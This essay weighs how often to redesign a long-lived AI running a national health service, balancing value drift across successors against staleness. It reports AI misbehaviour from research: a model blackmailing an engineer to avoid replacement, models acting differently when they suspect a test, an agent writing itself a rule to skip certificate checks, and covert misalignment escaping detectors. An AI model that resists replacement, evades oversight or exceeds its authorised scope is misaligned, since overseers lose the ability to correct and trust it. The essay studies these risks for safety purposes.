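# How often to redesign a long-lived AI: drift across successors against the staleness of one system

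## The choice between redesigning an AI system and keeping it

Whether to repair or replace a car or office software is mostly a question of money. For a very capable AI system it is also a question of safety, because the system acts on goals and habits it acquired in training, and nobody can yet guarantee that a replacement will acquire the same ones. Keeping the old system avoids that danger, but another slowly grows as the world changes and rivals build better systems. A system that suited its first users may serve later generations badly.

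In an imaginary case, a superintelligent system (one that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) runs a national health service, allocating hospital beds, designing drugs and planning for epidemics. It has to stay useful and corrigible for 300 years, where corrigible means disposed to let its overseers correct, change, replace or shut it down. The overseers are a standing body that decides when a new system takes over. Their membership turns over every few decades, so whoever judges the system in year 290 will know its founders only from documents. The 300 years is an assumption, chosen to be long enough that a good launch alone cannot ensure the system stays useful and corrigible.

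If overseers order an AI system to halt a vaccination programme and it estimates that halting will cause 4,000 deaths, a corrigible system reports the estimate and halts. An incorrigible one might report the estimate and carry on vaccinating, or carry on secretly without reporting it. Corrigibility matters to redesign because each new system has to acquire it afresh, and because the overseers can only bring in a new system if the old one is still corrigible.

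Value drift is movement of a system's goals or dispositions away from those its builders intended. For example, the first system might always accept a patient's refusal of treatment, while the third, trained partly on records of the second, overrides one refusal in ten thousand when the expected gain in life-years is large, though nobody chose that change. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now meets. Its training data might have contained no patients with laboratory-grown kidneys, for instance, when a fifth of the ward now has them. One such shift may do no harm. Staleness is the growing mismatch between an unchanged system and a changing world as these shifts accumulate. In year 80 the system still seeks consent from next of kin under a family law that parliament repealed in year 50, and it spends a week on a drug design that a neighbouring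 country's newer system finishes in an hour. The second problem, a shortfall in ability, is also called capability lag. A patient may not be able to tell whether a bad decision came from value drift or staleness.

### Copying, patching and redesign

Talk of "replacing" an AI system tends to run together three operations with very different dangers.

The first is exact copying, which moves the same system, bit for bit, onto new hardware. Over 300 years the overseers will do this many times, and it is close to harmless. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay on whether advanced AI could hold an institution to fixed values for millions of years, explains why. The overseers can keep several copies of the data, compare them, and use the majority value for each bit. As long as errors strike the copies independently, the chance that a majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies.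 If each copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two out of three are wrong is about three in a trillion, and the chance that three out of five are wrong is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. For a system of a hundred trillion bits, three copies would still leave some 300 wrong bits after a check, while five would leave a single wrong bit about once in a thousand checks. (Better codes get the same protection with much less storage.) Computation can be protected in the same way, by running each stage on several machines and passing on the most common answer. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre at once, so the copies have to be kept far apart. The essay includes all this among its solid conclusions, and it is hard to see a reason to disagree.

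A patch changes a system in service but leaves most of it as it was. Examples are adding documents, tools or memory, or doing light further training. In a redesign, engineers build a new system with a new architecture or new training, and they have to instil its values again. The new system is a successor generation, and the one it replaces is the incumbent.

Only patching and redesign raise the question of drift by design, because they are meant to change the system. Overseers can compare a copy with the original and treat any difference as a fault. With a patch or a redesign, they want some differences, such as knowledge of the new kidneys, and dread others, such as a new attitude to refusals. Comparing bits cannot separate the two. After a redesign there may be nothing left to compare, since the numbers inside the successor need not correspond to those inside the incumbent. The overseers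 then have to test how the successor behaves or inspect its workings with whatever tools exist by then.

Patching an AI system is usually probably much milder than redesigning it, but it can still allow drift. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction protects data and calculations but does not prevent changes that come from processing new data correctly. A system that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. This learning does not change goals that are stored separately, but it can shift goals that are spread across many heuristics and intuitions, as human values seem to be. Goals also depend on concepts. For example, "prevent avoidable deaths" depends on what the system counts as a death, and a century of progress in reviving cooled brains could change that without anyone editing the goal. The essay's conclusions here are noticeably more tentative than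 its conclusions about copying. It reports no credible objection to keeping values stable, but it does not claim to have identified every source of drift. Its main remedy is to return systems often to a well-tested earlier state, which erases whatever they had learned since.

The essay argues, roughly, that some founders might prefer a single AI system that mostly shares their values, and never has to make another imperfect handover, to a long line of human generations with a flawed transfer between each. This argument for never redesigning the system assumes a dominant institution that can prevent the use of rival AI systems, so its own need not be competitive. In the extreme case, the institution can also halt technological progress so that novel situations stop arising. Under those conditions staleness nearly disappears. A health service has no such power, and its patients probably wouldn't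 want it to halt progress, so a system it never redesigned would become more outdated every year.

### Step risk and state risk

The dangers of drift and staleness build up differently. People incur a step risk each time they make a transition, while a state risk accumulates with the time they spend in a condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but also lists an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. People therefore have a general reason to leave a risky state early. They have no such general reason to hurry through a step risk, because the danger comes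 with the transition itself, and whether to postpone it depends on the particulars.

In the 300-year case, redesign is a step risk, incurred at each changeover, and ageing is a state risk, which accumulates while a system stays in use. Suppose an ageing system had a constant 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year. The chance of disaster would be about 1 percent over ten years and about 9.5 percent over a hundred. A constant rate understates the risk, since staleness grows. A redesign with a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong carries that risk once, whether the successor then serves for ten years or a hundred. So the overseers can reduce the total risk from ageing only by accepting more from redesign, and vice versa.

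Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares a related choice, when to launch superintelligence, to a decision about heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease who declines an operation faces a small daily risk that adds up, while one who accepts it faces a much larger risk on the day but gains many years if all goes well. In Bostrom's simplest model, remaining life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so a launch lengthens expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone stays below about 97 percent.

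That number does not apply to the health service, for two reasons. The benefit is smaller, since a successful redesign only yields a newer system doing the same job. The redesign also has to be repeated, because the successor starts to go out of date as soon as it takes over. A risk worth taking once for a thousand extra years of life may not be worth taking repeatedly for routine renewal.

The division between risk taken at each redesign and risk that accrues with time is not exact. A successor with slightly wrong values may do nothing noticeable for forty years, so the overseers take the risk at the changeover but learn the result much later, after the people who approved it have retired. The size of the change may also depend on how long they waited to make it. Patches don't fit neatly into either category, because each is a tiny change, but a system that takes in new documents every day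 goes through so many that their risk behaves more like one that accrues with time.

### The same dilemma in ordinary software

The choice between redesigning a system and keeping it predates AI. David Parnas (1994) opens *Software Aging* with the objection he expects from fellow computer scientists, that a program is a mathematical object, mathematics does not decay, and a program that is correct today will be correct in a hundred years. He calls this "true but not really relevant". *AGI and Lock-in* comes close to the same objection when it remarks that AI systems, unlike dictators, "wouldn't age". Both points are true of a program's bits, which do not decay.

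Parnas names two causes of software ageing. The first, "lack of movement", is a form of staleness in which the owners fail to change a program as needs change. A program can age this way "even though nobody has touched it". His own first program, from 1960, would still have worked perfectly if he could have found a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would have used it. In 1960 users submitted decks of cards and waited hours or days for an answer. By the 1990s they expected one at once.

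The second cause is "ignorant surgery". A program's designer usually has a simple idea in mind, and people who do not know that idea change the code in ways that contradict it. Later maintainers have to know both the original rules and all the exceptions. After enough changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. The documentation also falls behind because everyone is in a hurry. Parnas reports that observers in the industry's early years documented cases where each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error, and that often the only choice was to abandon the product or at least stop repairing it. Ignorant surgery is the more worrying of the two causes for overseers who mean to patch one AI system for a century.

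He also thought ageing was inevitable. Good engineers design a program so that likely changes affect only a small part of it, but they have to predict those changes, and over the years some predictions fail.

Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady reached a similar conclusion by studying successive releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) proposes a "law of continuing change": people go on changing a system in use until someone judges it cheaper to "freeze and recreate it". A second law holds that a system's structure decays as people change it, unless they do specific work to prevent that. Most OS/360 releases added fewer than about 400 modules, and all three that exceeded that level had problems. One needed an unplanned clean-up release, the other two ran late and performed poorly, and the last of the three ended with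 the operating system splitting into at least two. Belady and Lehman also observed that every release meets conditions its testers did not foresee, which is a form of distribution shift, so new faults always surface.

Lehman's law of continuing change, as later worded in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001), is that people must continually adapt a program or it becomes progressively less satisfactory. The law covers programs that work on a real-world problem, such as running a health service, but does not directly cover programs judged only by mathematical correctness against a fixed specification. Spending data are consistent with the law. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reported that about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance, defined as every change after first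 installation.

Early critics of Lehman's laws of software evolution complained about loose definitions and reliance on one untypical product, and the 1976 analysis did rest on only twenty-one observations of OS/360. Lehman and Ramil answer with later data from several other industrial systems, including a banking system and a defence system, which they find broadly consistent with six of the eight laws, including the first two. This evidence seems enough to trust the claim that useful software needs continual change, but we can infer much less from it about the rate of change, and nothing about change over three centuries.

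The analogy with obsolete software also fails in an important way. Users of an obsolete program gradually move to something better, but patients cannot easily leave a national health service run by a superintelligent AI. That AI would presumably advise its overseers on whether to replace it. It can also learn as it works, and so make some of the needed changes to itself.

Parnas wanted someone responsible for a product's long-term future to approve every design, and a department with the power to veto changes that save time now at great cost later. He also wanted buyers to plan for replacement from the start, as sensible car owners do, and the industry to slow itself down by imposing standards. He said hardly anyone worked this way. Under Lehman's first law, a system changes until somebody judges it time to start again, but the law does not specify who.

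The health service has to settle how many times to redesign the AI system that allocates its beds, and who decides. The overseers are supposed to decide, but builders with a new system to sell and neighbours with a faster one will try to influence them, and the current system's own advice may also sway them. Let T be the redesign interval, the time between one successor generation and the next. Over the 300 years, a T of ten years means thirty systems and twenty-nine redesigns, and a T of fifty means six systems and five redesigns. With no redesigns, the system of year 1 is still allocating beds in year 300.

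## How errors add up across redesigns

If the health service's builders redesign the system twenty-nine times, they have twenty-nine chances to install one whose values are slightly off. How much that matters depends on what happens to each error afterwards. One error may be fatal at once. Others may persist in later systems, where new errors add to them or happen to cancel them, and the next engineers will find and remove some. How the errors add up differs from case to case, and so does the value of capping N, the number of redesigns.

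### Four models of accumulation

In the simplest model, every redesign carries the same independent chance p of lasting failure, meaning one the overseers never manage to repair, perhaps because the successor resists correction. The line of systems then has a (1 − p)^N chance of surviving N redesigns. If p is 1 percent, the chance of survival is 90 percent over ten redesigns, 37 percent over a hundred and 5 percent over three hundred. For the health service, the chance of surviving the three centuries is 75 percent with a redesign every ten years and 95 percent with one every fifty. Halving p raises the chance of survival about as much as halving N.

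The other three models treat drift as a distance. Suppose the overseers could score how far a system's values lie from the intended ones, on a scale where the system becomes dangerous at 10 units, and suppose a single redesign typically shifts the score by 1 unit. (Nobody has such a scale. It only makes the models comparable.)

If the shifts are independent and as likely to go one way as the other, the score follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the target is s√N, where s is the size of one shift. That distance is 2.2 units after five redesigns and 5.4 after twenty-nine, so a cap that cuts the number of redesigns almost sixfold cuts the distance by a little more than half. The cap helps more if there really is a cliff at 10 units. If the shifts follow a bell curve along a single scale, the chance of crossing the cliff at some point is roughly one in ten over twenty-nine redesigns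 and around one in a hundred thousand over five.

A steady bias is worse than random shifts. If every redesign pushes the values the same way by an amount b, the distance after N redesigns is bN. For instance, builders might always prefer the candidate that saves slightly more life-years, and so move the system a little further from respecting refusals each time. If b is 0.2 units, a fifth of the random shift, the bias is trivial in any one redesign, but it carries the system 5.8 units in twenty-nine redesigns and over the edge at fifty. It is also very hard to detect. With random shifts of 1 unit on top, the overseers would need records of about a hundred redesigns to distinguish the average shift clearly from the noise, and by then the bias alone would have moved the system 20 units.

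In the last model, each redesign removes a fraction r of the inherited distance from the target and then adds its own random shift. The typical distance levels off at s/√(r(2 − r)), which is 1.7 units when r is 0.2. It reaches 1.6 after five redesigns, so capping N barely reduces it. Even the distance caused by a steady bias b is bounded, at b/r, which is 1 unit in this example.

| Model | Formula | 5 redesigns | 29 redesigns | 100 redesigns |
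|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failure, p = 1% | survival (1 − p)^N | 95% | 75% | 37% |
| Random walk, s = 1 | distance s√N | 2.2 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Steady bias, b = 0.2 | distance bN | 1.0 | 5.8 | 20 |
| Pull towards the target, s = 1, r = 0.2 | distance settles at s/√(r(2 − r)) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The three distance models are versions of one equation. If the present system is at distance d, its successor is at distance (1 − r)d + b + e, where r is the strength of the pull, b is the bias and e is the random shift. Setting r to zero gives the random walk, with or without a bias. Setting r to 1 means that the engineers start afresh from the founders' documents, so the distance never exceeds the error of a single redesign. Drift therefore accumulates only if errors carry over from one generation to the next. Even with a pull, one very large shift can put a successor too far out to correct,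 as in the model of independent failures. A line of successors probably faces both accumulating drift and sudden failures of this kind.

All these figures assume that a redesign is equally risky however long the overseers waited for it, which probably flatters long intervals.

### Spending a fixed risk over many successors

If the risk p is the same at every redesign, however small, the chance of surviving endless redesigns is zero. The chance can stay above zero only if the risk falls fast enough over successive generations. If p_k is the risk at the k-th redesign and every p_k is below 1, the chance of surviving all of them is the infinite product of the terms (1 − p_k), which is above zero exactly when the sum of the p_k is finite.

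Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum of the risks, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks from some generation onward total less than one half, so the line has a chance above one half of surviving all of those generations. Multiplying that chance by the finitely many earlier terms, none of which is zero, gives a number above zero.

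Suppose the risk of failure is 1 percent at the first redesign and falls as 1/k, where k is the number of the redesign. The risks add up to infinity, so failure is eventually certain, though the line would still have an 87 percent chance of surviving a million redesigns. If the risk falls as 1/k² instead, the risks add up to about 1.64 percent, and the line has about a 98.4 percent chance of surviving forever. For a service that has to last 300 years, the infinite case matters little. The overseers need to choose a total risk they can accept and divide it among the redesigns they expect to make. A total of 1 percent over twenty-nine redesigns allows about 0.034 percent for each.

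In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worried that an AI system that rewrites itself might make far more than twenty-nine changes. Over a million self-modifications, a total risk of 1 percent allows a risk of only one in a hundred million for each. Testing cannot establish a risk that low, so they studied agents that approve a change only on proof. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which would approve another in turn, like tiles repeating on a floor. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because it implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, across the board, that whatever it proves is true. In the most straightforward design, an agent can therefore approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, so the reasoning gets weaker with each generation.

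They found only partial technical ways round the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. All of this work concerns idealised agents, and nobody can yet state the values of a trained neural network precisely enough to start proving that they will persist.

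A more practical approach replaces proof with statistics. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) was a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the candidate to beat the incumbent on a declared score in a statistical test. The overseers fix a total error probability δ at the start and divide it among the tests. For example, they can allow the k-th test an error of δ/[k(k + 1)], and these errors add up to no more than δ however many tests there are. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ, even if the tests are not independent of one another. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up part of δ, so nobody can keep resubmitting a candidate until it passes by luck.

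The problem occurs even on toy tasks. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of forty rounds each, in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, a rule that adopted any candidate scoring better on eight quick trials made at least one non-improving change in 76.5 percent of the runs.

Under an error budget, later tests also need only moderately more cases than earlier ones. With δ at 1 percent, the first test may err with a chance of 0.5 percent and the twenty-ninth with a chance of about 0.001 percent. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, a candidate that is truly better by one percentage point needs about 290,000 test cases to have a 90 percent chance of passing the first test, and about 480,000 for the twenty-ninth. The number of cases grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks.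 The schedule allows the largest chance of error for the earliest successors, which seems backwards if later systems are harder to test. If the overseers knew the number of redesigns in advance, they could divide δ equally among them.

I would not rest much of the case for frequent redesign on this, because the guarantee covers a fixed score on a fixed distribution of cases. After parliament changes family law, the old score measures the wrong thing, and Wu and colleagues state that a change to the evaluation needs a separate argument. They also require that candidates cannot touch the evaluator, and they distinguish certifying one trained model from certifying the procedure that trained it. A certificate for the third system therefore gives no assurance about the fourth, even if the same team builds it in the same way. Above all, a system can have a higher average score and still have a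 disastrous disposition that the test cases never trigger. Hundreds of thousands of cases are strong evidence about average performance, but they come from one redesign. The overseers would need almost nine thousand redesigns without a lasting failure to show directly that such failures happen in fewer than 0.034 percent of redesigns.

### Inheritance from one generation to the next

In practice, successors learn from their predecessors. Developers use existing models to write training data, grade answers and find faults, and the health service's own records would consist largely of the current system's decisions. If each team of engineers started afresh from the founders' documents instead, the distance models would hardly apply.

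Experiments show that undesirable traits can be passed on this way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), cites work on "subliminal learning", in which a trait passed from one model to another through generated data that did not visibly express it, so filtering the data for the trait would not be enough. As far as I know, the effect appeared only when the two models shared the same or a closely matched starting point, so a redesign with a new architecture might well block this route. The survey also cites evidence that deliberately implanted hidden behaviours can survive later safety training, which suggests that r may be close to zero for faults that the training does not elicit.

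In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a cleaner case of inheritance in Hyperagents, a system that edits both its own working code and the code that proposes the edits. When experimenters slipped in tasks involving websites with untrustworthy security certificates, the system wrote itself a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks. The paper also summarises a study in which classifiers trained over ten generations showed widening gaps in accuracy between groups of people. In another, a language model's political bias grew over three updates, and grew more when the training text was synthetic than when it was real.

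Redesign risks are not independent when each system inherits from the last, and this usually makes the total risk higher. Suppose the first redesign has a 1 percent risk, and each redesign raises the risk of the next by a twentieth because the successor learns from a slightly worse teacher. The chance of surviving twenty-nine redesigns then falls from 75 percent to about 53 percent, while the chance of surviving five barely changes. In this case, a cap on N reduces risk much more than the simple formula suggests.

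Dependence between failures can also raise the chance of survival. Suppose the overseers do not know whether their method of instilling values is sound, and it is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 2 percent of redesigns. The average risk is still 1 percent per redesign, but the chance of surviving three hundred redesigns is about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent if failures were independent. A long clean record would then be evidence that the method is sound. However, it is hard to tell which kind of dependence one has. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, since they may share some other cause, such as the same flawed test.

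### Drift that survives selection

Overseers will reject successors that look bad, but this may not keep later systems aligned. In November 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explored what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable measures.

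Suppose modifications occasionally produce misaligned systems, and a lie detector catches most of them. The developers correct the ones they catch, though some drift again later, and the ones the detector misses stay as they are. Over time, undetectable misalignment becomes more common, even though every check was sensible. New detectors slow this down but don't stop it. Developers already know a version of this problem from training a language model against a fixed reward model for too long, which teaches the language model to exploit the reward model's flaws.

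The authors raise a good objection to their own argument, which assumes that alignment is a rather specific condition that random changes tend to disturb. Misalignment that escapes every detector is also a specific condition, so it is unclear why systems would drift into it. They answer that there may be many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, but they admit that nobody seems to have tested this.

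One simulation explored how fast such drift might go, using 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each has its own randomly chosen chance of drifting and its own degree of detectability, and selection removes the agents that drift in a detectable way. Alignment fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps. The agents that drift easily are removed first, so the remaining agents are less and less prone to drift, and the expected time until an agent drifts grows roughly linearly. The risk of drift therefore falls as 1/k, the borderline case in the finite-sum condition, where the total grows without limit but very slowly.

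The result depends heavily on the starting population. The slow decline came from a distribution with many agents whose chance of drifting was close to zero. With fewer such agents, misalignment had more time to build up before the decline levelled off.

I doubt the health service could count on drift being that slow. The simulation slows drift by discarding drifters from a large population over many steps, whereas the service has one system at a time and at most a few dozen changeovers. Its builders could imitate selection by making many candidates and testing each in simulated decades of work, but they would learn only about the kinds of drift that those tests bring out.

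The evidence from real models is thin. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two language models without selecting for alignment, then gave them invented email requests in which obeying the law conflicted with preserving themselves. LLaMA-70B hardly drifted. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which does not fit the hypothesis either. They say they do not know why the two models differed. They also mention that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning looks mostly benign, although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents, and guess that it "will either end up being inaccurate, or unproblematic", while leaving it open for more powerful systems. That seems about right to me, although two fine-tuning runs could not have settled the matter.

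### Measurements over repeated cycles

In *SAHOO* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tried to measure drift directly while a system improved its own work. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, split equally between writing code, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions, and let it revise its answers for up to twenty cycles. A "goal drift index" compared each answer with the original in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. They used a small calibration run to set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

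The average drift index was 0.32 for code, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, all below the threshold. It rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Quality improved by 18 percent on code and 17 percent on mathematics, but by less than 4 percent on truthfulness. On the truthfulness tasks, the researchers also counted 170 breaches of the rules they had set, more than half of them fabrications. Drift trended mildly upward on average, but only 68 of the 189 tasks showed this trend. The paper is careless in places, reporting in one passage that 27.5 percent of tasks converged and in another that 91.5 percent did.

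I don't think the levelling-off is evidence for the model with a pull towards the target, though it looks similar. Each cycle gave the same AI model a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, but did not retrain it. The index could rise without any change in the AI's values, because correcting a wrong answer also moves it away from the original. The index stops rising once the AI stops revising its answers. Sahoo and colleagues note that a detector of this kind cannot reveal a fault present at the start, and that human oversight may fail against very capable or deceptive systems. Their work shows that one can monitor a chain of revisions with few resources, but it provides very little evidence about a chain of redesigns.

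The surveys of recursive self-improvement from autumn 2026 find much the same gap in research on long sequences of changes. Pu and colleagues list how far researchers have followed such systems: 15 self-edits in one study, 20 or 40 rounds of experience in another, two training cycles in a third, and 100 search iterations for Hyperagents. These units are not comparable, and none of the studies follows a succession of redesigned systems in long service. Some safety studies are shorter still. One method that promotes the safest candidate in each round went through one to three accepted rounds. Pu and colleagues call it an open question whether alignment and behavioural constraints persist when a system revises its own means of improvement and reuses it over longer sequences. Gong and colleagues point out that several changes may each pass their own safety check and still be unsafe in combination.

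No one has measured p, s, b or r for a real succession of AI systems, so any figure for the health service, including the 1 percent used here, is an assumption.

### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the most hopeful argument about r in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. The overseers want to find and fix flaws, so a system that broadly wants to help them has a reason to want that too. If it notices that it has begun overriding one refusal in ten thousand, it reports this. If they ask it to help design a successor, it tries to make the successor correctable as well. On this view, the builders need only make a system corrigible enough for this process to start. A system with nearly right values of its own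 has less reason to invite correction, because by those values a correction would be a mistake.

If Christiano is right, the fourth model applies, and much of the case for fewer redesigns falls away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doubter, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that corrigibility is unnatural for any system that plans effectively towards goals, since nearly every goal is easier to reach if nobody can change the system or switch it off. If so, systems would tend to drift away from corrigibility unless their builders kept preventing it. I don't find this decisive for systems that do not single-mindedly pursue one outcome, but nobody can promise that the health service's twentieth system will be of that kind.

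A flaw can also impair a system's ability to notice it. Suppose a successor's concept of consent has shifted, so that it counts a patient's silence as agreement. It can sincerely want to report every violation and still find none. The pull towards the target corrects only errors that the system or its overseers can recognise, and these may not include the worst ones.

Correcting a system may also make later corrections less effective. Clymer and colleagues built a second toy model, with four parameters, in which training rewards the system for looking aligned to a detector, and occasional nudges push it towards misalignment. Whenever the detector caught a problem, training made the system somewhat more aligned but also made the detector somewhat less reliable. Alignment eventually collapsed in the basic version, but it held up once they added a penalty for weakening the detector. Such a penalty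 might exist if the detector relied on internal features that the system also needs for its work. In the terms used here, r can shrink with each correction, at a rate that depends on details nobody knows yet.

Christiano's argument is strongest for a system that keeps changing in small steps and can report on itself along the way. In a redesign, the incumbent can influence its successor only indirectly, by giving advice, writing training data or checking the result. A corrigible incumbent would probably do these things well, but the new training could still put the successor outside the valley from the first day, with nothing to pull it back toward corrigibility.

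Researchers could test part of this by starting with a model that has a known, slight resistance to correction, letting each model help train its successor, and measuring whether the resistance grows or shrinks over a dozen generations. The result would be much more useful than further theoretical argument.

### The record of recent model generations

The closest thing to a real succession is the series of models that developers release every few months. Most come with a system card, a document that reports the developer's safety tests. The cards do not show steady decay. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, working for a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared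 its values. In September 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported large improvements on similar tests.

The same card shows why it is hard to put numbers from successive cards into a formula. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some cases. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be real, and some may come from the model recognising the test. Clymer and colleagues worry about this sort of gap between apparent and actual alignment. Developers also change their tests between cards, for good reasons, so a lower score on a new test is weak evidence of a trend. These models do not serve for decades, so a slow-acting fault would never show up.

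A newer model does not always behave better than its predecessor. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. GPT-6 Astra had passed well enough to be released. Testing did, however, catch the successor's problem before release.

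For the health service, the case suggests splitting p into two parts: the chance that a redesign goes wrong, and the chance that the tests miss it. If one candidate in five is faulty and the tests miss one fault in twenty, about 1.2 percent of the successors that pass will be faulty, assuming that every sound candidate passes. The overseers can lower that figure by improving the tests, without redesigning less often. The estimate holds if, when a candidate fails, the builders study the fault and build a new candidate with the cause removed. If they instead train the failed candidate until it passes the same tests, the tests may now miss half of the faults, and about 11 percent of accepted successors would be faulty. At that rate, the chance of getting through five redesigns without accepting a faulty successor is only a little better than even.

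## How a system left unchanged goes stale

Since any redesign can go wrong, the overseers of the health service might decide to keep the first system unchanged for all 300 years. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, would stay the same. But what it does in year 80 would also depend on the inputs it receives then, and whether it does well would depend on what the right responses have become.

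The system's weights encode a rule, f. D_t is the mix of situations that arise in year t, and y_t(x) is the right response to situation x in that year. The error rate in year t is the chance that f(x) differs from y_t(x) when x comes from D_t. If the system is left unchanged, f stays the same while D_t and y_t keep changing. D_t changes when patients arrive with conditions unlike any in the training cases, and y_t changes when the law, the medical evidence or the meaning of a word changes. Attackers choose x to make f fail. If the system keeps a memory, x also includes a record of its past, which influences what it does next.

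### Cases that training never covered

Suppose the system errs on one in a thousand familiar cases and one in twenty unfamiliar ones. At launch, nearly every case is familiar. If the share of unfamiliar cases rises by half a percentage point a year, a fifth of cases will be unfamiliar by year 40. The system will then err about once in ninety cases, eleven times as often as at launch.

Language models show this sort of decay within a few years. Each has a training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events from 2015 to 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and dropped notably for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs in 2023 and 2024. Most of the models also refused more often to answer questions about the latest period. A refusal is better than a wrong answer because it lets a user, such as a doctor, know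 to look elsewhere.

The decline looks more gradual when the test is general skill at predicting text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared models' training years with the years of the text they predicted, in three large collections. The models' excess loss, a measure of how much worse they predicted, was smallest when the two years were close and grew smoothly as they moved apart. It grew more when the text was newer than the training than when it was older. The paper also infers that old test results predict future performance less well than recent ones. For the health service, the tests the first system passed at launch therefore lose value as evidence, even though the system has not changed since.

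Some of the measured decay may be an artefact of how the test questions are worded. In *Test of Time* (2025), researchers used a language model to write questions from research papers, and eight leading models showed no decline on papers that appeared after their cutoffs, over a span of 26 months. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, the decline appeared. Rephrasing existing coding and Wikipedia questions, without changing the solutions, also removed the decline. One explanation is that models do well on older questions partly because they have seen the wording before, so a drop after the cutoff exaggerates how much ability they have lost. General skills may also age more slowly than particular facts. A single test is therefore not enough to establish how fast a model ages.

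A frozen system may also be wrong about what year it is. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. It dismissed the news articles he showed it as fakes until he turned on its search tool. An order from the overseers that cites a law passed in year 60 might look just as fake to a system trained in year 1. Staleness can therefore weaken corrigibility even if the system is as willing to obey as before, because it may not recognize its overseers' orders as real.

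An old system may also mistake a real situation for a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reran a version of the blackmail scenario from the Claude Opus 4 system card. The model attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. An old system is more likely than a new one to misjudge which it is in, because the real world looks less and less like the one it learned from. For example, it might shut down a hospital ward's ventilation because it thinks it is in a drill.

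### Concepts whose meaning moves

The founders require the service to treat competent adults only with their consent. In year 1, patients consent by saying yes to a doctor or signing a form, and the system learns what consent is from millions of such cases. Suppose that by year 100 most people have a software assistant that has followed their choices since childhood and answers routine questions for them. One night, a patient's kidney begins to fail. The service asks for permission to operate, and the assistant says yes while the patient sleeps.

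At least two rules fit all the cases from year 1. On a strict rule, consent is a decision that patients make after hearing the risks. On a loose rule, it is a yes that arrives through the patient's authorised channel. Training did not favour either rule, because in year 1 the decision and the yes always went together. Whether the system operates now depends on which rule its weights happen to encode. Under the loose rule, the service may operate on thousands of people a year who were never asked, even though its weights and the founders' sentence have not changed.

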